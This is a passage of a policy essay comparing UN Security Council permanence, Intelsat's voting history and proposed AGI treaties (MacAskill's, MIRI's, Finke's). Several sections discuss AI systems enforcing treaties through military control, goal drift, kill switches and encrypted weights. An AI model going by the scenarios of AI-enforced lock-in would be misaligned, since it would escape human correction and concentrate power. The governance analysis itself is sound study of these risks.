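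Institutions can also change for reasons other than power. A research group in Munich, whose findings CAS (2020) published, objects that theories like Lipscy's assume challengers always bargain with threats. Some use "rhetorical coercion" instead, which makes their outside options matter less. The African campaign for permanent seats could be an example, since it relies heavily on charges of historical injustice. So far it has won a promise in the Pact for the Future but no permanent seats.

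The Council is also only one case, and its predecessor behaved differently. The League of Nations gave Germany a permanent seat on its Council in 1926, six years after the League began. Brazil wanted one too, rejected the offer of a "semi-permanent" seat and left the League for good. Germany left in 1933. A council with permanent members can therefore change quickly or collapse. The UN's Council has done neither in eighty years, which is a long time for an international body but is no evidence about what would happen over a thousand or a million years.

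### What ended past arrangements

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list reasons governments have fallen or changed course, and argue that each could matter less after AGI. The table lists these reasons alongside what has happened to the Council's permanent seats.

| Source of change | Their example | What AGI might alter | Effect on the permanent seats since 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no outsiders to fear | None: no country has conquered a permanent member |
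| Ageing and death | New leaders changed communist policy in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems do not age, and people can copy them | None: the seats outlived the founders |
| New technology | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | Surprises would stop once people had invented everything important | None: the first nuclear test came weeks after the Charter's signing |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or allow it | Loyal AI systems would do the soldiers' work | Two seats changed hands after the Chinese revolution and the Soviet collapse |

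Some of these effects may be small. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which indicates that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

The last column is a problem for the argument because death, new technology and revolution have not removed a single permanent seat, even without AGI. These factors explain why governments fall, but international bodies, if Lipscy is right, decline when their members leave or bypass them. AGI would therefore make the biggest difference to an international body if it stopped members from doing either.

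### A treaty that enforces itself

MacAskill describes a way to do it. He starts with a single dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely:

- It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
- It gives that AGI the means to succeed. The AGI might run the country, or every military and police robot might be built to obey the constitution and to prevent anyone from making robots that don't.
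- It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, in many places, so that no one accident or attack can destroy them all.
- As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original and uses it to check that they still have the goals they started with.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

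Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty between them. They would also need a verifiable agreement that all military and law-enforcement AI in both countries was loyal to the treaty. This would depend on much better interpretability, the science of working out a system's aims from its weights. MacAskill thinks it possible "in principle at least". He adds that both sides might want such a treaty to avoid the waste of economic conflict or war, and that it would not have to last for ever.

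Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that groups that disagree could jointly design AI systems to embody a compromise, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it.

Governments today comply with a treaty only for as long as they choose to. Under MacAskill's scheme, a government that changed its mind would be opposed by its own army and police. If the treaty forbade using force without permission, the government could not do so, as governments did in Kosovo and Iraq. Nor could it leave, as Brazil left the League of Nations. An AGI institution built this way would have more control over its members than the Security Council has ever had.

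### Copies, checks and dominance

Storing data reliably is the easy part. If an archive holds three copies of a piece of data, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption, a majority vote among them will be wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, it will be wrong about once in a hundred million.

Voting among copies works only if their errors are independent. If the original training gave the AGI a slightly wrong goal, every copy has that goal and the vote is unanimous. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably pursue an intended goal. They suspect that enough time and effort would produce an adequate solution, but they do not predict one in time.

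Goals might also drift as the systems learn. A freshly loaded original has not drifted, but it knows nothing of what has happened since its training, so somebody has to brief it and could influence its answer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose loading several copies, briefing each one differently and letting them argue. An institution that still feared drift could forbid the kinds of reasoning that might cause it, even if that halted progress in philosophy. The three researchers call the arguments about storage and fending off rivals solid, but those about goals somewhat less certain, because they cannot show that they have excluded every source of drift.

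The argument about rivals applies only to an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, at least for a time. Two countries with a treaty might not have that. A third country could overtake them both, and even a perfectly enforced treaty would then divide a shrinking share of the world's power. MacAskill answers that technology might come to favour defence so strongly that each country could keep what it had. But past periods when defence had the advantage, such as the age of castles, all ended.

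An institution could become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It is a fair reply to the objection that the Council's eighty years are not permanence, since an arrangement might need only a few secure decades at the right moment to become permanent. But the Council is a poor example, because its permanent members have kept the same veto since 1945 without using it to make their position more and more secure. Britain and France now support enlargement, partly because they know their own seats are open to criticism.

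Finally, governments would have to agree to all this, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect agreement to be a much bigger obstacle than cost. A state that refused to join the UN without a veto seems unlikely to hand its army to a system it cannot recall.

### Bargains that are possible only early

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a case for some lock-in, which has so far looked like a danger to avoid. Its argument is that parties need to commit to an agreement while the outcome is still uncertain, just as an owner needs to insure a house before lightning strikes it.

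In the paper's example, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources. Each has an even chance of gaining an AI lead large enough to end up with 10,000 units and leave the other with 1. They could instead agree now to take 5,000 each. Suppose each side values every tenfold increase equally, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. On that scale, the midpoint between 1 and 10,000 is 100, so the gamble is worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, and the deal gives each side fifty times that amount.

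An equal split stops being possible as the outcome becomes clearer. Once one country has more than about a 92% chance of winning, it would rather gamble than split equally. At 95%, it would want at least 6,300 units to agree to a deal. The other country would still accept almost anything, so a deal remains possible, but the terms would favor the country that is ahead.

This is a good argument for settling some shares early and making them binding, but the numbers depend on two assumptions. The first is that governments value each additional unit less than the one before. A government that valued every unit equally would consider the gamble worth about 5,000 units and would gain nothing from the deal. The second is that the two governments roughly agree on the odds. If each is 95% sure it will win, each demands 6,300 of the 10,000 units, and they cannot reach a deal.

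A time limit would make such a deal easier to sign but less valuable. Forethought gives the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as a precedent. The treaty provided for a review after thirty years, partly because the signatories did not know what Antarctica's resources would be worth to them, and that provision may have made the treaty possible. But if one side is ahead at the review, the new terms will favour it, so both sides may start racing to get ahead as the date approaches.

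The deal also has to hold when one side could gain by breaking it. In a comment published with Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the paper, a reader objects that stronger parties have often broken their agreements. Forethought suggests several remedies, including an impartial, AI-controlled military force built by both countries, and is "more hopeful than not" that something would work. An early bargain may therefore need technology that could also make an unfair bargain permanent.

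Forethought also argues that nobody outside such a deal would be worse off, and that two powers are better for the world than one. That may be true if the alternative is a single winner. But in the example, two countries divide the future between themselves, and the other 191 UN members have no part in the negotiation. The great powers settled most of the Charter in much the same way at Dumbarton Oaks.

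## Founding power and amendment rules in Intelsat and two AGI proposals

Governments can try to stop founders from keeping their shares permanently by signing a treaty that they must later renegotiate. They did this with Intelsat, which they set up in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites, and the United States lost its voting majority nine years later. MacAskill models an AGI project on Intelsat in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

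Other researchers want to use a treaty to stop the most advanced AI rather than build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents a draft treaty with no end date. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a similar agreement lasting five years.

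| | Founders' shares | Whose consent a change needs | Expiry | Right to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, 1945 | Five vetoes | Two thirds of members, including all five permanent members | None | No clause |
| Intelsat, 1964 | US 60.1% of votes, with a floor of 50.5% | Two thirds of members, holding two thirds of the votes | When new terms replaced it (target: 1970) | Three months' notice |
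| Intelsat for AGI | US 52%, eight other founders 15% together | Two thirds of votes; in one version, also two thirds of founders | Five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner | No clause |
| MIRI draft | US and China, one veto each | US and China | None; review every three years | 12 months' notice, and surrender of large AI chip clusters |
| Finke's agreement | No weighted votes | The parties | Five years, plus two if the parties agree | Four months' notice |

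### How the United States lost its majority in Intelsat

The United States could have built a satellite system by itself. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it took on partners largely because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing a system on other countries would have spoiled that. It also needed those countries to allow ground stations and to reserve radio frequencies for space.

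The founders based votes on each country's expected use of the system, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls counted too, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share to 60.1%. Later members could have at most 17% of the votes between them. The founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room, but the American share could not fall below 50.5%.

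That was enough to win any ordinary vote. The *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964), as reproduced in the Philippine Supreme Court E-Library, required 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, or 72.6% at the start, for fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, budgets and launches. Neither Washington nor the other members, who had 39.9% in all, could decide these matters alone. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% together, so Washington also needed some European votes. After sixty days of deadlock on certain matters, such as a particular contract or launch, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 points, which those three countries could supply.

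These terms were interim. The agreement required Intelsat's governing committee to report on permanent terms by 1 January 1969 and to consider, as one option, keeping the interim terms permanently. The US government had to call a conference within three months of the report, and governments were to aim for new terms by 1 January 1970.

The United States gave the committee a paper in October 1967, which is in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*. The committee reported in December 1968, and the conference opened in February 1969. Governments had so many competing proposals that a preparatory committee met three times that year to narrow them down. Around the time of a second conference in early 1970, Japan and Australia offered a compromise, and a working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft.

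A final conference opened in April 1971 and agreed on the text in May. President Nixon congratulated the negotiators on finishing "after over 2 years", in remarks published by the American Presidency Project. The new terms took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late. The United States kept its majority in the meantime.

The permanent terms, set out in the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1971), capped each board member at 40% of the votes and divided any excess equally among the others. A substantive decision needed two thirds of the votes, from at least four board members, so the United States could still block one by that route. But the board could also pass a decision if all but three of its members agreed, whatever their share of the votes, so the United States now needed three allies to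 be sure of blocking it.

Each country's share also followed its use of the satellites from then on, so no founding share was permanent. Comsat, the American company that had managed the system since 1964, would lose that job after six more years.

### Why Washington agreed

The United States did not have to accept any of this. The new agreement needed the support of two thirds of the members, holding two thirds of the votes, so it could not take effect without Washington. The 1964 terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so the United States could have kept its majority by refusing every proposal. On paper, its founding share was as well protected as a permanent seat on the Security Council.

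Forethought attributes this to an earlier trade, in which Washington gave up later influence in exchange for speed and early control. Everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans wanted to bargain again later. The American negotiators expected to have to make promises about the permanent arrangement to get control of the interim one, and they tried to make the interim one last as long as possible.

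Control mattered at the start because members had to choose the type of satellite early. The telephone company AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations and would have served mainly rich countries. The US government wanted satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which poorer countries could use with simpler equipment. It got them, and by 1969 the system covered every inhabited continent.

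This explains why the United States made the promise in 1964, but it doesn't explain as well why the country signed in 1971, when it had its satellites and could have stalled. One likely reason it didn't stall is that any member could leave on three months' notice, and a global network is worth little without other countries' ground stations. Members could still leave under the permanent terms. The government in Taipei did so in 1976, and the government in Beijing joined the next year.

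The deadline mainly ensured that talks took place. It came with a date, a government responsible for calling the talks and a rule that every party must have some say in policy, but it did not automatically take anything away from the United States. Article 109 of the UN Charter, by contrast, allows a review conference but does not require one.

Forethought cautions that if American dominance in AI grows over time, Washington may be less willing to trade later influence for early control.

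### Who could block a decision in "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's plan is specific enough to check, though he expects many of its details to be wrong. Member countries would build AGI together and ban large training runs outside the project. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are essential to making advanced chips. China could join later, but he presumes the United States would not accept it as a founder.

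Countries' votes would depend on their equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The project would reserve 10% for countries that followed its rules and sell the remaining 23% in stages to later members. Companies could buy equity but would get no votes.

The United States could carry ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals and limits to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. If all the equity carried votes:

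- The United States could block a major decision alone, because everyone else would have only 48%.
- Any four founders could block one, because only five would be left. Four of the smaller founders might do this with about 7.5% of the votes.
- The non-founders could not block one, even if they all voted together. They would have 33%, and the nine founders would have 67%, just over two thirds.

The second rule gives the smaller founders a check on the United States, but the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves it out. Under that draft, major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, need only two thirds of the votes.

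This could let the United States amend the treaty alone. Suppose that members count only equity that carries a vote, and that companies buy the full 23%. The United States would then hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes. The same would be true before anyone had bought the 23%. The United States would have at least two thirds of the votes whenever 22% or more of the equity carried none. The draft does not specify whether members would count votes this way. This is probably an oversight, since MacAskill wants "meaningful constraints on US power" for the most important decisions, but it would matter most in the amendment rule.

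### What happens when the interim terms end

MacAskill's draft calls for permanent terms within five years of AGI's arrival or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If AGI arrived in 2030, for example, the members would have until 2035.

The draft has no rule for whose consent the successor would need, or for what happens if the members fail to agree on one. If they followed Intelsat's example, the founding terms would continue until something replaced them, and the United States could keep its 52% by refusing every alternative. The founders could also extend their terms by amending the treaty to move the deadline. Under the appendix, the United States and the other eight could do this with their 67%, even if every later member objected.

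If the terms lapsed instead, the smaller founders would have more bargaining power. MacAskill proposes that the leaders of every founding country have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. He would also encrypt the AI's weights and divide them among the founders, if technically feasible, so that decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders. These measures are meant to stop Washington from seizing the project. They would also give Washington a reason not to let the talks fail, but only if the switches still worked after five years of AGI and the other founders were willing to shut down systems that their own economies might rely on.

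The start of the five years is also open to dispute. MacAskill's definition of AGI is strict, since the AI must also work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AI had reached that point. Choosing the committee is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently choose it alone and so influence when the five years began.

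Leaving would be harder than it was in Intelsat, because the draft has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a country can leave a treaty without a withdrawal clause only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A country that left and then trained large models without permission would lose its access to AI-related trade.

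### The case for interim terms and fixed votes

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why the terms should be temporary. If AI progress is fast enough and one project is far enough ahead, that project might become a world government in practice. Designing a good world government is very hard, and people would do it better after more thought and with help from AGI and superintelligence.

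This is a good reason not to settle everything at the start. But waiting also means negotiating after one group may have gained enormous power. In 1964 the Europeans could expect a better deal later because they thought they would catch up. The smaller founders of an AGI project might be much weaker after five years of AGI, and they would be relying on advice from systems run by a project in which the United States had a majority. MacAskill's draft tries to address this by requiring limits on the AI's goals, such as a ban on loyalty to any one country. The renegotiation could be fair only if those limits worked.

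The same Forethought note recommends that countries' votes be fixed and weighted. Votes should be fixed because countries might be able to increase their populations very quickly after AGI, through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. If every person had a vote, the fastest-growing country could take control. Votes should be weighted because equal votes for countries would give about 100 small states at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Weighting would also make the project more acceptable to the US government.

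Forethought admits that these two aims conflict. Suppose two countries start with equal populations and equal votes, and one country's population then grows tenfold. Each of its citizens now has a tenth of the voting power of a citizen in the other country. If members adjusted the votes to correct this, they would reward the population growth that fixed votes are supposed to discourage.

Intelsat's permanent terms avoided the problem by tying votes to use of the satellites, which cost money and which nobody could increase quickly. Use of AI might be much easier to inflate. But fixed shares can also last too long. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey, gives the example of the World Bank, where American influence is now out of proportion to what the United States pays. At the IMF, amendments need 85% of the votes,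 and the United States is the only country that can block them alone.

An interim arrangement could make fixed voting weights safer, since members could correct them when it ended. That works only if the members who benefit from the old weights can't extend them, and MacAskill's draft treaty doesn't prevent such an extension.

### MIRI's amendment rule

MIRI's draft agreement would ban the largest AI training runs, monitor large clusters of AI chips and restrict some research. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would set policy and decide by consensus. Each Council member could also veto decisions by the agreement's technical body.

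| | UN Charter | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopts an amendment | Two thirds of the General Assembly | The Executive Council, by consensus |
| Who must then ratify it | Two thirds of members, including all five permanent members | Nobody |
| Who can block it | Any permanent member, or just over a third of all members | The United States or China |
| Review conference | If two thirds of the Assembly and nine Council members call one | Every three years, with all parties invited |

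The Charter lets the permanent members block an amendment but not pass one by themselves. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could do both. Other countries could suggest amendments, and the Council would have to send them its own proposals with an explanation, but they would have no vote. They could discuss the agreement at review conferences, but Article XIV gives those conferences no power to change it.

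Scher and colleagues give three reasons for this design. No agreement could work without the United States and China, because they lead the world in AI. An agreement is also easier to adapt to new technology when few parties have to approve changes. Finally, the need for consensus makes it harder for either country to weaken the limits under short-term pressure. Scher and colleagues expect that other states with significant power or leverage over AI may join the Council, and they leave its final membership to negotiation.

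These are good reasons to let the Council change technical limits quickly, but the draft already lets the head of the technical body change some limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days before the Council has to approve them. Speed is a weaker reason for giving two countries sole control over the agreement's purposes and structure. According to the commentary on the draft, major revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but under Article XIV two parties are enough.

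The Council could grow faster than the UN Security Council has, because the United States and China could add a member without asking anyone else. They would have little incentive, since each new member would gain a veto. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China. Even if the Council grew, those two countries would keep some privileges. Article IV names them as the countries whose inspectors must approve medium-sized training runs, so changing that would take another amendment.

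The agreement has no end date, so its founders would never need to renew their terms. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, but the articles don't include them. Either country could keep the restrictions in place by refusing to amend them.

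A country could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Before it left, it would have to destroy or hand over its equipment for making advanced chips and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence after leaving, other countries could respond with sabotage or military force. Scher and colleagues want leaving to be difficult because one country's departure could restart a race. But the threat to leave probably helped make Washington compromise over Intelsat, and that threat would be much less useful to smaller countries under this proposal.

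The draft would give the United States and China control over a ban rather than ownership of AGI, which counts in its favour. Scher and colleagues argue that stopping superintelligence would itself prevent an extreme concentration of power and give governments time to build better institutions. But the two countries would also decide when the ban ended, and so when any joint project to build superintelligence could begin.

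### Agreements that end unless the parties renew them

Finke also assumes a limit on AI training but proposes a different default. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke chose four months, roughly the fastest time in which a frontier data centre has been built, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

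A deadline would shift bargaining power toward the country with the least to lose from ending the agreement, because no member could keep the old terms by refusing new ones. That might be the country with the best AI, since it would start any new race ahead. Finke assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. But if American leaders feared the race as much as everyone else, their lead would give them less leverage, and a government that worried less about the dangers could hold out for concessions.

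Finke recognises that a fixed end date has other drawbacks. Developers could spend the five years preparing to expand as soon as the limit ended, and interested groups would know exactly when to lobby. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of the parties approve the next phase if unanimity looked too hard to reach. That would make renewal easier but would also create a privileged group much like the permanent members.

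Nuclear treaties show that a deadline can end an agreement or make it permanent. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term. The two governments extended it by five years just before it was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has expired.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five countries as nuclear-weapon states, the same five that hold permanent seats on the Security Council. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. They still hold a review conference every five years, but the states without nuclear weapons can no longer bargain by threatening to let the treaty expire.
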